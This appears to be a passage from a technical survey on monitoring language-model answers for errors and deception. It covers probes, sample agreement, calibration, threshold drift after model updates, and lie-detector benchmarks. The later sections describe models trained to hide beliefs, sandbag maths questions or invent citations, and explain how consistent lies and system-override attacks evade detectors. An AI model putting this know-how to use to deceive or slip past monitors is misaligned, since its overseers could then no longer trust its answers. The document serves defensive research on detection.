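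## Setting up a monitor that uses both measures

A monitor that combines the two measures samples several answers to each question, picks out those the model repeats, and uses an internal measure to decide which of them a person should check. How well this can work depends on what access the model's provider allows, which errors do harm, and how many alarms reviewers can handle.

### What the available access allows

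If the monitor has access only to text, it can measure agreement, but it can barely rank the repeated answers because they all have the same agreement score. It can still reword the question or look the answer up.

Token probabilities provide an internal measure, but some providers return fewer than a method needs, so it is worth testing what an interface returns before designing a monitor around it. Pawar and colleagues requested the five most likely candidates for every token from Llama 3.3 70B and three GPT models (4.1-mini, 5.1 and 5.4), but GPT-5.4's interface returned only one. A single candidate has a rescaled probability of 1, so its entropy is always zero, and any score based on the alternatives loses most of its information. Keeping three candidates instead of one raised the AUROC of an entropy-based score from 0.621 to 0.721 on questions about finance and law, but made no difference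 on reading comprehension.

Closed models don't expose the hidden states that a correctness probe needs. The nearest substitute is to run the answer through an open model and apply the probe to that model's hidden states, as in the cross-model method described earlier.

The designer also has to decide which errors matter, because some kinds are easier to detect than others. In Wang's study of financial questions, probes detected answers with the wrong sign better than other computation errors. If a wrong sign could reverse a trading decision but a small rounding error would do no harm, the designer should label the test answers by type of error as well as right or wrong. Otherwise, the overall detection rate could come mostly from harmless errors.

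### How many alarms to expect

Suppose a model gives 10,000 repeated answers, of which 400 are wrong, and a probe flags half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones. It flags 200 wrong answers and 960 right ones, so 17% of the 1,160 flagged answers are errors. Of the 8,840 answers it doesn't flag, 200 are wrong, which is an error rate of 2.3%, compared with 4% without the monitor.

The same probe gives very different results when the model is wrong more or less often:

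| Wrong among 10,000 repeated answers | Flagged | Wrong among the flagged | Wrong among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,040 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 400 | 1,160 | 17% | 2.3% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 56% | 12% |

Whether the monitor is worth having depends on how much an undetected error costs compared with a review. In the middle row, a reviewer finds one error for every 5.8 flagged answers, compared with one in 25 answers picked at random and one in 44 unflagged answers. If an undetected error costs less than about six reviews, none of the answers are worth checking. If it costs more than 44, every repeated answer is worth checking, and the probe only helps to decide which to check first. Between those values, only the flagged answers are worth checking. These thresholds assume that reviewers recognise every error. If they miss a fifth of them, each error found in the flagged answers takes about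 seven reviews instead of six.

The example assumes a somewhat better probe than Wang's best, which had an AUROC of 0.77 on repeated answers. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, catching half the errors at a 10% false-alarm rate corresponds to an AUROC of 0.82. On the same assumption, Wang's probe would catch about 40% of the errors at that false-alarm rate, and 2.7% of the answers it didn't flag would be wrong.

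If reviewers have time to check only 300 answers instead of 1,160, the designer can raise the threshold until the probe flags only 300. With the same bell curves, about 90 of those would be errors, and more than three-quarters of all errors would go unflagged.

The designer sets the threshold using repeated answers that are known to be right and were not used to train the probe. The threshold is the score that a chosen share of these answers exceeds, and that share is the false-alarm rate. This method is unreliable for very low rates. Chen and colleagues recommend measuring how many errors a detector catches when it raises false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of right answers. With 1,000 right answers, that threshold would depend on a single answer, so the test needs tens of thousands. Pawar and colleagues used more practical limits, from 1% to 15%. Raising the limit from 5% to 15% caught many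 more errors on three of their seven datasets but hardly any more on two others. The best method also changed with the limit on some datasets, so it is better to compare methods at the false-alarm rate the reviewers can handle than by AUROC.

### Calibration on repeated answers

As mentioned earlier, a probe that is well calibrated on all answers may be badly calibrated on the repeated ones. Suppose a probe gives a 40% chance of being right to 500 answers, and 200 of them are right:

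| Answers scored at 40% | Number | Right | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied across samples | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| Repeated in every sample | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| All | 500 | 200 | 40% |

Anyone who trusted the 40% score would reject the repeated answers, although four in five are right. In the time-zone example, a probe like this would give "Russia" a 60% chance of being wrong, but repeated answers with that score are wrong only 20% of the time. Repeated answers may also be right less often than their score suggests, particularly on questions that invite a common misconception.

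Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, show how such errors cancel out. They generated artificial data in which the stated confidence was too high in one cluster, correct in a second and too low in a third, and the usual plot of confidence against accuracy looked nearly perfect. To recover the hidden pattern, they trained a network to place inputs with similar calibration errors close together, then averaged the errors among neighbours. The correlation between estimated and true errors was 0.95. Across four benchmarks and twelve language models, they found that calibration often differed between kinds of input, but the size of the difference varied widely by model and dataset.

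The samples already show which answers the model repeats, so a monitor for repeated errors doesn't need this method to find its main subgroup. The method could still find other groups among the repeated answers, such as answers on a subject where the probe is overconfident.

A large error in a small group can also have little effect on the average. If repeated answers to legal questions make up 5% of the total and their scores are off by 30 percentage points, they add only 1.5 points to the overall calibration error. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) avoids this by computing the error within each group and reporting the largest, which here would be at least 30 points. With many small groups, the largest error will be partly due to chance, so each group needs enough marked answers.

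Detection also has to be measured on repeated answers alone. Chen and colleagues recommend computing AUROC separately for the answers a method rates as most and least uncertain. They argue that consistency's high AUROC on standard benchmarks isn't enough, because easy cases dominate the average and the most damaging errors are the ones the model repeats. The tests described earlier support this, since semantic entropy did about as badly as guessing on repeated errors. How much this matters in practice depends on how many repeated errors the model makes.

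Precise figures for this subgroup require many marked answers, because 1,000 repeated answers contain only about 40 errors if 4% of them are wrong. Changing the prompt can also make the figures out of date, because the same level of agreement can then correspond to a different error rate. Ding had GPT-4.1-mini answer graduate-level science questions directly and after written reasoning. Under both prompts, at least 80% of the samples agreed in 59% of the results, but the majority answer was wrong in 39% of these cases without reasoning and 28% with it.

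### Combining the signals

Averaging the two measures is the simplest way to combine them, but it works poorly for repeated answers. Suppose a monitor averages the disagreement between samples with the probe's estimated chance of error. A repeated answer with a 60% estimated chance of error scores (0 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.30. An answer with 50% disagreement and a 20% estimated chance of error scores (0.5 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.35. The monitor would flag the second answer before the first, even though it was built to catch answers like the first. Among repeated answers, the average gives the same ranking as the probe alone, because they all have zero disagreement.

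Averaging can still improve calibration. Ding combined agreement, P(True) and confidence stated in words by averaging their ranks on 50 science questions. The combined score had a calibration error of 0.13, compared with 0.30 for agreement alone, but its rank correlation with correctness was almost the same, at 0.30 compared with 0.31 for agreement alone.

Multiplying the measures is worse for this purpose. CoCoA, one of the methods that Pawar and colleagues tested, multiplies an answer's token uncertainty by its average difference in meaning from the other samples. If all the samples mean exactly the same thing, the result is zero, however uncertain the tokens are. In practice, small differences in wording keep the score slightly above zero because the method measures meaning with embeddings.

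To deal with this, Pawar and colleagues propose a Gated method that uses semantic entropy if the samples fall into two or more groups by meaning. If there is only one group, it uses a classifier based on token features such as entropy, the gap between the top two candidates, and how much confidence varies between samples. They train the classifier only on questions whose samples form a single group, so varied answers can't distort it.

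The gate's two scores are on different scales, so a single threshold is hard to justify. Ten samples that split 9–1 have a semantic entropy of 0.33, while the classifier returns a probability between 0 and 1. A repeated answer with an estimated 40% chance of error would rank as more suspect than a 9–1 split, but there is no basis in the method for comparing 0.40 with 0.33. A designer could set a separate threshold for each branch or convert both scores to estimated error rates.

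Their Stacked method trains one classifier on the token features and the measures of meaning together, and uses it for every question. They also tested TopK, which adds the average token entropy to the variation in confidence between samples and needs no training. They compared the methods in 26 combinations of model and dataset, by AUROC over all questions:

| Method | Basis of the score when all samples agree | Best or tied for best | Needs marked answers for training |
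|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic and spectral scores | Nothing, or small differences in wording | 1 | No |
| TopK | Token entropy and variation in confidence | 5 | No |
| CoCoA | Token uncertainty times small differences in wording | 7 | No |
| Gated | Classifier on token features | 3 | Yes |
| Stacked | Classifier on all features | 11 | Yes |

The counts add up to 27 because two methods tied once. Stacked was within 0.05 of the best AUROC in 20 of the 26 comparisons, which makes it a reasonable first choice if marked answers are available. But no method was best in every comparison. For GPT-5.4, methods without training led or tied in six of seven comparisons, perhaps partly because the classifiers had only one candidate per token to learn from. The datasets had 30 to 200 questions each, and on every dataset the leading method's confidence interval overlapped with at least one other method's.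 The comparisons also included answers that varied across samples, so they don't show which method catches the most repeated errors.

A separate analysis gives some idea of how much token probabilities help with repeated errors. Depending on the dataset, all the samples fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions that produced a hallucination. Of these, 21% to 56% had a lower TopK score than the typical good answer whose samples also fell into one group. An uninformative score would put 50% below that level. Token uncertainty was therefore quite informative about repeated errors on some datasets and useless on at least one.

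A probe on hidden states can add information that the tokens lack. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) used four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and trained a logistic regression with two inputs, an entropy score and the output of a correctness probe. On trivia, semantic entropy had the higher AUROC for Llama 3.2 3B (0.884 against 0.813) and the probe for Qwen3 4B (0.888 against 0.844). The rank correlation between the two was only 0.34 to 0.54, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes. Many of Qwen's answers, both right and wrong, had zero entropy, and the probe often gave the wrong ones higher risk scores. The combination generally did better than entropy alone, with the clearest exception on difficult medical questions.

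### Abstaining to meet a target error rate

A system can withhold flagged answers instead of sending them to a reviewer. Phillips and colleagues chose a target error rate, then used a separate set of marked questions to find the most permissive threshold that kept the error rate among the answers given within that target. They tested this on new questions by measuring the gap between the actual and target error rates, averaged over targets from 5% to 30%.

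Entropy alone failed at strict error targets. For Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, it left the actual error rate well above the target, while the combined scores brought the rate closer. This happens because once a system has rejected every answer that varies, the remaining answers all have the same agreement score, so it can't use that score to decide which of them to reject. In Wang's study, 23% of Qwen's repeated answers were wrong, so a threshold on agreement alone could not have brought the error rate below 23% without rejecting everything.

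Even a perfect detector has to reject some answers to meet a target. If a share $\mu$ of answers is wrong and the target is $\alpha$, the best possible system rejects only wrong answers. Rejecting a share $a$ leaves an error rate of $(\mu - a)/(1 - a)$. Setting this equal to $\alpha$ gives the minimum share it must reject:

$$a_{\min} = \frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, recommends calculating this minimum rejection rate before building anything. For Qwen's repeated answers and a target error rate of 10%, it is (0.23 − 0.10) / 0.90, or about 14%. With the actual probe, rejecting 30% of the repeated answers, the larger review budget, would still have left 13% of the rest wrong. If users would not accept losing 14% of the answers, the designer needs a better model or a looser target, because no detector can reach 10% by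 rejecting fewer.

Kotte also combined several scores, but this improved AUROC only slightly and did not increase the number of cases where the system could guarantee its target. Kotte's scores were all computed from the model's outputs, while Phillips and colleagues, who report improvements, included a probe trained on hidden states. This difference suggests that adding a new source of information helps more than processing the same samples in another way, though the two studies also used different models and measures of success.

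### What to do with a flagged answer

Asking the model the same question again is of little use here, because an answer reaches this stage only if the model has already repeated it. Asking the model to check its own answer is also a problem, because assistant models are more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that confidence in one cluster of wrong answers was close to zero when they came from a user but as high as 60% when they appeared as the model's own. Any self-check should therefore present the answer as somebody else's.

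A second model may share the first one's mistake. Of the 46 science questions mentioned earlier, Ding found 14 that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got wrong. The two models chose the same wrong option on 10 of those (71%), when 38% would be expected by chance. With Claude Opus 4.7, the figure was 6 of 12, which chance could explain. Disagreement is more useful than agreement because it shows that at least one model is wrong, though not which one.

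A larger model is not always more accurate. Ding simulated a system that passed questions with low agreement to more expensive models, ending with GPT-4.1. The system answered at most 36% of questions correctly, while using the mid-sized GPT-4.1-mini for every question got 40%. These models are now old, but the designer of a new system can check whether the second model is more accurate on flagged questions.

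An outside source is the best check where one exists. Chen and colleagues recommend breaking a long answer into single claims and checking each against a suitable authority, such as a database, a search engine, or a proof checker for mathematics. A list of time zones by country would quickly settle the running example. The source needs to be reliable, because a model that reads a false page may simply repeat it, as in the "Oliver Trump" example.

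While it waits, the system also has to either withhold the answer or show it with a warning. If it withholds everything the probe flags in the example of 10,000 answers, it withholds 960 right answers along with 200 wrong ones. If it shows them with a warning, users still get the right answers, but some will rely on the wrong ones despite the warning.

Reviewers should also check a random sample of unflagged answers. Otherwise, the only estimate of the error rate among those answers will be the 2.3% from old test data. In the example, 300 randomly chosen unflagged answers would contain about seven errors, which is too few to measure the rate precisely but enough to detect a large increase.

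### When the model or its inputs change

A probe is trained on hidden states from one version of a model, and an update can change what those states mean. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models, updated the models in twelve ways, and tested the original probes on the new versions. The probes detected things such as harmful requests and personal information, not wrong answers. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of tests. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%, depending on the method. Newly trained probes recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still in the hidden states but in a different direction.

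The size of the effect varies. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), training a model to refuse unsafe requests lowered the AUROC of standard probes by 8 to 10 points on Qwen2.5-3B. On Qwen2.5-7B, the paper's "global" probes lost only 0.1 to 1.2 points on average, so the difference may come from the type of probe as well as the model.

A threshold can stop working after a model update even if AUROC is stable, because the update can shift all the scores without changing their order. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this with probes for harmful prompts, using thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless ones. In 11 of 18 tests on public model updates, the false-alarm rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.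 In another test, detection of harmful prompts fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUROC changed by at most 0.006 across the 18 tests.

They corrected the false-alarm rate without new labels by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and setting the threshold again. In nine tests of this method on the first group of updates, the average rate returned to within 4% of its target. A more elaborate repair, which maps the new hidden states back to the old ones, preserved AUROC but often left the false-alarm rate wrong. Duan found that this kind of repair fixed every damaged probe, but judged success by AUROC, so the two results are compatible.

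The simple repair takes an extra step for a correctness probe. A harmless prompt is still harmless after an update, but the new model may give a different answer to a stored question, or give the old answer less consistently. The designer therefore has to draw new samples and mark the answers before resetting the threshold. This takes little work when the questions have known answers, because a program can do most of the marking.

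The inputs can also change while the model stays the same, sometimes because an attacker wants them to. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained probes to detect wrong actions by models that use tools such as email and banking software. They trained only on ordinary tasks, then tested the probes on other tasks, with and without attacks. These are the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-14B:

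| Condition | Probe | Token entropy | Disagreement between samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.677 |
| Prompt injection | 0.702 | 0.763 | 0.718 |
| Tool poisoning | 0.731 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| System override | 0.431 | 0.758 | 0.730 |

Under system override, the probe tended to rate wrong actions as safer than right ones, while the other two measures still worked. The cause is unknown. The probe still worked under the other two attacks, and system override was the only condition in which its disadvantage was statistically clear for any of the three models tested. This is a good reason not to let a reassuring probe score cancel an alarm from token entropy or sampling, though it doesn't show that probes generally fail under attack. Agents can also repeat a wrong course of action, so there is reason not to let consistent samples cancel an alarm from the probe either.

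### What the monitor cannot certify

A designer may want a guarantee that no more than a certain share of the answers that pass are wrong. Conformal risk control, the family of methods that Kotte studied, provides one by adding a safety margin to the error rate observed on marked answers. In its simplest form, the upper limit is

$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\hat r$ is the observed error rate, $n$ is the number of marked answers that passed, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee is false. Suppose 1,000 marked answers pass the monitor in the base-rate example and 2.3% of them are wrong. With $\delta$ at 10%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so the monitor can guarantee only an error rate below about 6%. That is worse than the 4% observed without any monitor. A tighter formula that takes advantage of how rare the errors are gives about 4%. The monitor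 probably does reduce errors, but 1,000 marked answers are too few to guarantee much of a reduction.

Kotte tested three such methods on 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. At strict targets, even the most powerful method could give a guarantee in only 80 combinations. In most of the others, the model was wrong too often.

The guarantee also holds only if new questions resemble those used to set the threshold. When Kotte moved thresholds from one dataset to another on which the model's error rate was above the target, the system missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold as results came in did not fix this, although it helped when conditions changed gradually. Operators therefore can't certify a monitor's error rate on a new subject, after a model update or under attack until someone has graded answers from those conditions.

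Even a valid guarantee applies only to the average over many answers. With an error rate of 2.3%, the model could be almost always right on most subjects and wrong a fifth of the time on one of them. The guarantee also doesn't show that any single answer is right, since a wrong answer such as "Russia" can pass the monitor even when few of the answers that pass are wrong. Passing the monitor doesn't show that the model was honest either, because the labels used to train and calibrate the monitor record whether each answer was right, not whether the model believed it.

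## Using the disagreement to look for deception

A monitor that compares sample agreement with an internal measure can help catch errors, but a disagreement between the two is not enough to show deception. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, and doubt is weaker than that. Suppose a model repeats "Russia" while a probe gives that answer a 40% chance of being right. The model may still be giving its best guess, just as a person who gives Russia a 40% chance, and every other country less, is guessing honestly when they answer "Russia".

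### A lie needs a contrary belief

When a model repeats an answer that internal measures score as doubtful, the answer could be a guess, a mistake or a lie. A low score is expected for a guess because the model has weak support for it. If the answer is a mistake, the probe may be responding to a type of question the model often gets wrong, even if nothing in the model conflicts with the answer. If it is a lie, the hidden state may contain information that contradicts the answer, but a correctness probe only indicates that the answer is probably wrong. The mismatches that Liu and colleagues labelled "deception" in 2023 are ambiguous in the same way.

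A lie that the model was trained to tell may produce no sign of uncertainty. Training can make a false statement as probable as a true one, so the model repeats it in every sample with high token probability. A correctness probe may also miss the lie if the probe was trained only on honest attempts to answer.

A model can lie by giving a correct answer. If it believed that Russia had the most time zones and answered "France" to mislead the user, it would be lying, but a grader would mark the answer correct.

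Researchers also differ on what else a lie requires. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) adds that the speaker must want the listener to accept the statement as true. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) doesn't require that intention, but does require the model to know that its statement is false in context. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compares a statement with what the same model says as an ordinary assistant. By that definition, a model that denies the Moon landing while playing a conspiracy theorist is lying, even if the user asked for the performance. Detection rates from these studies therefore don't all measure the same thing.

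Base rates are a further obstacle, because if lies are rare, few of the probe's flags will mark one. In the earlier example of 10,000 repeated answers, 400 were wrong and the probe flagged 1,160. Suppose that 10 of the 400 wrong answers were lies. Even if the probe flagged all ten, lies would make up only 0.9% of its flags, and if it flagged them at the same rate as other errors, they would make up 0.4%. For half of its flags to be lies, a detector that caught all ten could wrongly flag only ten of the other 9,990 answers, or about 0.1%.

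### Using consistency to establish a belief

Researchers who study lying ask the model a question when it has no incentive to mislead anyone, and treat an answer that is consistent across samples as evidence of what it believes.

The MASK benchmark has 1,500 examples, each built around a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for example by making it the spokesperson for a company with something to hide. Ren and colleagues then ask about the same proposition three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two questions about related details. A second language model identifies the answer each response commits to, and a program compares the answers. The response under pressure counts as a lie if the neutral answers agree and it contradicts them. If the neutral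 answers conflict, the example is recorded as "no belief" and not as a lie. Evasive answers don't count as lies either.

Suppose a model answers "Russia" under pressure. If it also answers "Russia" to every neutral question, it is mistaken but honest. If its neutral answer is always "France", MASK counts the answer under pressure as a lie. If its neutral answers vary, MASK records no belief and does not count the answer as a lie.

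This procedure separates honesty from accuracy, and its two extra questions help keep most cases of simple doubt from being counted as lies. A model that answered yes-or-no questions at random would give the same answer three times in a row 25% of the time. If it also answered the two related questions at random, it would pass all five checks only about 6% of the time. It would contradict itself under pressure in half of those cases, so about 3% of its guesses would be counted as lies.

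Ren and colleagues checked the automatic labels by hand on 150 examples and agreed with 86.4% of them. They also followed GPT-4o's answers with a prompt meant to remove the pressure, and asked whether the previous answer had been true. In cases the benchmark had labeled clearly honest or clearly dishonest, GPT-4o's reply matched the label 83.6% of the time.

The benchmark also shows that lies aren't always consistent. GPT-4o lied on 44.5% of examples when it answered once, but on 63.0% it lied at least once in ten runs of the same pressure prompt. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that it lied in about 71% of runs on the examples where it lied at least once. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same calculation gives about 63%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are historical, but they show why a monitor that examines only repeated answers could miss many lies.

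Von Klinski and colleagues use a shorter test. They call an answer the model's "default belief" if the model gives it consistently as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. To check this, they draw five answers at temperature 1 and discard any question the assistant gets wrong. By the earlier calculation for runs of identical answers, five matching samples show only that the answer has a probability of at least about 0.55. That is probably enough for their questions, which concern well-known facts such as whether the Earth is round. On harder questions, a nearly undecided model could pass the same test.

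### Where a stable answer falls short of a belief

More samples would show more clearly that an answer is stable, but a stable answer is still weaker evidence than it seems. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives several reasons. The most serious for a monitor is that questioning can't expose a lie the model tells consistently. If a model always gives the same false answer, with or without pressure, MASK will record the lie as its belief and score the model as honest.

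The opposite error occurs when a prompt changes what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini insisted that it was Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. The effect disappeared when they told it to "pretend" to be Qwen, so it probably wasn't simply obeying the prompt. A test that compared the two contexts would find a contradiction and classify it as a lie, although Gemini may have been sincere in both.

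Role-play also makes the labels uncertain. In one MASK example, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether a facility is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with stage directions about its posture and steady gaze, then gave the President its word that nothing was wrong. MASK would count this as dishonest, but it reads like fiction written on request. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to have written such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers or machine-learning engineers. This is good evidence that the model can recognise the prompts as artificial but, as they acknowledge, weaker evidence that it had done so before anyone asked.

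A model can also give a false answer by reflex. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. The model has probably learned to respond to the name, without aiming to make Alice believe anything. They compare it to a dog that whines at the door because whining has led to time in the garden. We could test whether the dog is trying to fool its owner by watching what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical.

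A practical view of belief is that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict what the system does. Neutral answers are only a narrow part of that behaviour. We can usually guess what an animal wants and work out what it believes from what it does, but we are often unsure of both what a language model wants and what it believes. When a chatbot contradicts itself, nothing marks either statement as its real belief. An agent that edits files or sends messages provides better evidence, because its actions can contradict what it reports.

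Smith and colleagues conclude that deception detectors lack trustworthy test cases. Testing a detector requires examples known to be deceptive and others known to be honest, and each of these problems makes some of the labels doubtful. They argue that nobody can yet show that a detector works on the strategic deception that matters most, not that detectors fail. Labeling examples from the model's written reasoning helps when the model writes that it intends to deceive. But deception that the reasoning doesn't reveal gets labeled "honest", and future models may deceive without writing down their intention.

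### Testing detectors on models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to build better test cases. They began with ordinary prompted lies, using trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They then instructed or pressured the model to answer falsely. Across 31 open-weight models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, they tested four detectors:

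- The reasoning judge is another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the reasoning and the answer but not the instruction to lie.
- The instruction probe learns from hidden states recorded while the model completes factual statements under honest or dishonest instructions.
- The Did-You-Lie probe reads the hidden state at the model's yes-or-no reply when someone asks whether it has just lied.
- The unrelated-questions classifier uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as replies to 50 questions that have nothing to do with the suspected lie.

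All four worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between detection and a general measure of ability.

They then trained 13 models to hide something, starting from two closely related Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One group treated the user as a woman or a man but denied knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, one of these models reasoned that the user was female and used the feminine ending. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasoned that it knew and should deny it, then said it had no such information. Other models deliberately failed maths questions asked in English or invented academic citations.

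The researchers discarded any response whose reasoning didn't clearly show the hidden belief. Because they had trained the models on such reasoning, the models might have just been repeating it, so the researchers also looked for the belief in unfamiliar tasks. The two versions of the gender model relied on the trained gender in 60% and 78% of new cases where it was relevant. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems. This is much better evidence than a few answers that agree, because the belief affected the models even when they weren't asked about it.

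Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes, so guessing scores 0.5. These are median results for the detectors that don't read the reasoning, with prompted lies from the same two base models for comparison:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
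|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the drop comes from the threshold, which the researchers set so that 1% of ordinary responses would trigger an alarm. The instruction probe still ranked trained lies above honest answers 75% of the time, but at that threshold, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 means it caught only about 5% of the lies.

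Cooney and colleagues tested whether training had lowered the scores by giving one of the original Qwen models the gender instructions as a prompt. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on these prompted denials, so the training probably caused its decline. The instruction probe scored 0.50 and the unrelated-questions classifier 0.51, so both failed on this kind of lie even without that training.

The reasoning judge scored 0.82 on the trained models, down from 0.95 and 0.97 on prompted lies from the two base models. The test favours this judge, which reads the model's reasoning, because the researchers kept only lies whose reasoning revealed what the model believed. Any test built this way contains only lies that some method can detect. Cooney and colleagues describe this as a circularity, since proving that a model holds a contrary belief is already a form of lie detection.

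Older test models have a different weakness. The study reviewed seven families of open models trained to behave deceptively and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Many were built from Llama 3.3 70B, which often describes its own behaviour wrongly. Before any deception training, it wrongly said it had each of four hidden behaviours on 17.5% to 20% of the questions about that behaviour, compared with at most 2.5% for the two Qwen models. A poor detection result on a model built from Llama may therefore mean that the model wasn't lying.

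### Probes that confuse an unlikely answer with a dishonest one

A probe can learn the wrong thing even when its labels are correct. In September 2026, von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, on 8,916 responses from three models. Half were honest answers from the ordinary assistant. In the other half, the model played one of 15 characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a party member from Orwell's *1984*.

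The probes at first seemed to do well, with most scoring between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But every false answer came with a role-play prompt and every true answer with the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers removed this clue by placing both answers after the same role-play prompt. They also built tests in which truth ran against some other feature, such as how likely the answer was or whether it obeyed an instruction. These are AUROCs for Llama, where a score below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rate false answers as more honest than true ones:

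| Probe | Separate prompts | Same role-play prompt | False answer likelier | False answer obeys instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction probe | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.170 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.141 |
| Trained on role-played deception | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.393 |
| Trained on true and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 0.032 |
| New probe from the study | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

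The likelihood test matters most for a monitor that looks for internal doubt. Its prompt sets up a quiz that awards a point for each factually wrong answer. After sixteen rounds, most of them answered wrongly, the model has to say whether 11 is prime, and the false answer "No" is much more probable than the true one. Over the whole test, the average log-likelihood was −0.001 for false answers and −4.383 for true ones, which corresponds to probabilities of about 99.9% and 1.2%. A model sampled fifteen times would nearly always give the false answer all fifteen times, with no sign of doubt in its token probabilities.

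Outside such tests, true answers are usually the likelier ones. In the role-play data, the honest response had the higher likelihood in 83% of pairs. A probe trained on data like this can score well by classifying unlikely answers as lies, but it will then flag uncertainty as dishonesty. If a probe's suspicion score were −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the answer, an honest guess with a probability of 0.4 would score 0.92, and a well-rehearsed lie with a probability of 0.99 would score 0.01. Any threshold between the two would flag the guess and miss the lie. Like any score based on token probability, this one would also penalise a true answer that the model words in several ways. A monitor that used such a probe to look for lies among repeated answers would mostly find guesses and variations in wording.

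Real probes are unlikely to be this simple, and some passed the likelihood test easily. More of them had trouble with a test of obedience, in which the false answer followed a formatting rule, such as putting the number in square brackets, and the true answer broke it. Eight of the nine probe versions scored below 0.5 on this test. They seem to have learned that honest answers are those that follow the prompt's instructions.

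The researchers trained the new probe on simple true and false statements and on questions where the prompt demanded the wrong answer. Its perfect scores on the last two tests are unsurprising, since they chose this data to remove those two confusions. Its 0.976 on role-play is better evidence that the choice of training data helped. But other confusions remain to be found. On Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe scored almost perfectly on every test of this kind but only 0.171 when both answers followed the role-play prompt.

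### Matching probes to kinds of deception

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that several specialised probes might detect the range of lies that a single probe can't. They wrote pairs of honest and dishonest instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure, and trained a probe on each pair. Across 2,000 probes for Gemma 2 9B, the choice of instructions explained 71% of the variation in performance, while the choice of factual statements used in training explained only 2.5%.

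On ten sets of deceptive and honest responses, a probe with generic instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate examples, reached 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset gave 0.797, but the researchers chose after seeing the results, so some of the gain is luck. In a fairer test, they generated new examples of each kind of deception and checked whether the probe designed for that kind did best. The designed probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 kinds and beat the generic probe for 12. This supports choosing a probe to suit the threat, though doing so is far from reliable. These results also come from one small, older model.

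The most dramatic improvement also needs careful interpretation. On one part of MASK, the AUROC rose from 0.374 with the generic probe to 0.697 with the probe for lying under pressure, but reversing the generic probe's scores would already have given 0.626. Those scores contained useful information, but they tended to be higher for truthful answers than for lies. In one example, the generic probe flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, perhaps because the role called for a lie.

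*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found a similar gap between the information in the hidden states and what a transferred probe could use. On four kinds of lies, probes trained on other data had average AUROCs of 0.41 to 0.48. Probes trained on half of each dataset and tested on the other half averaged 0.93. That 0.93 is optimistic, because a probe can also learn features peculiar to a dataset, but with a figure that high, the lies probably left some trace in the hidden states.

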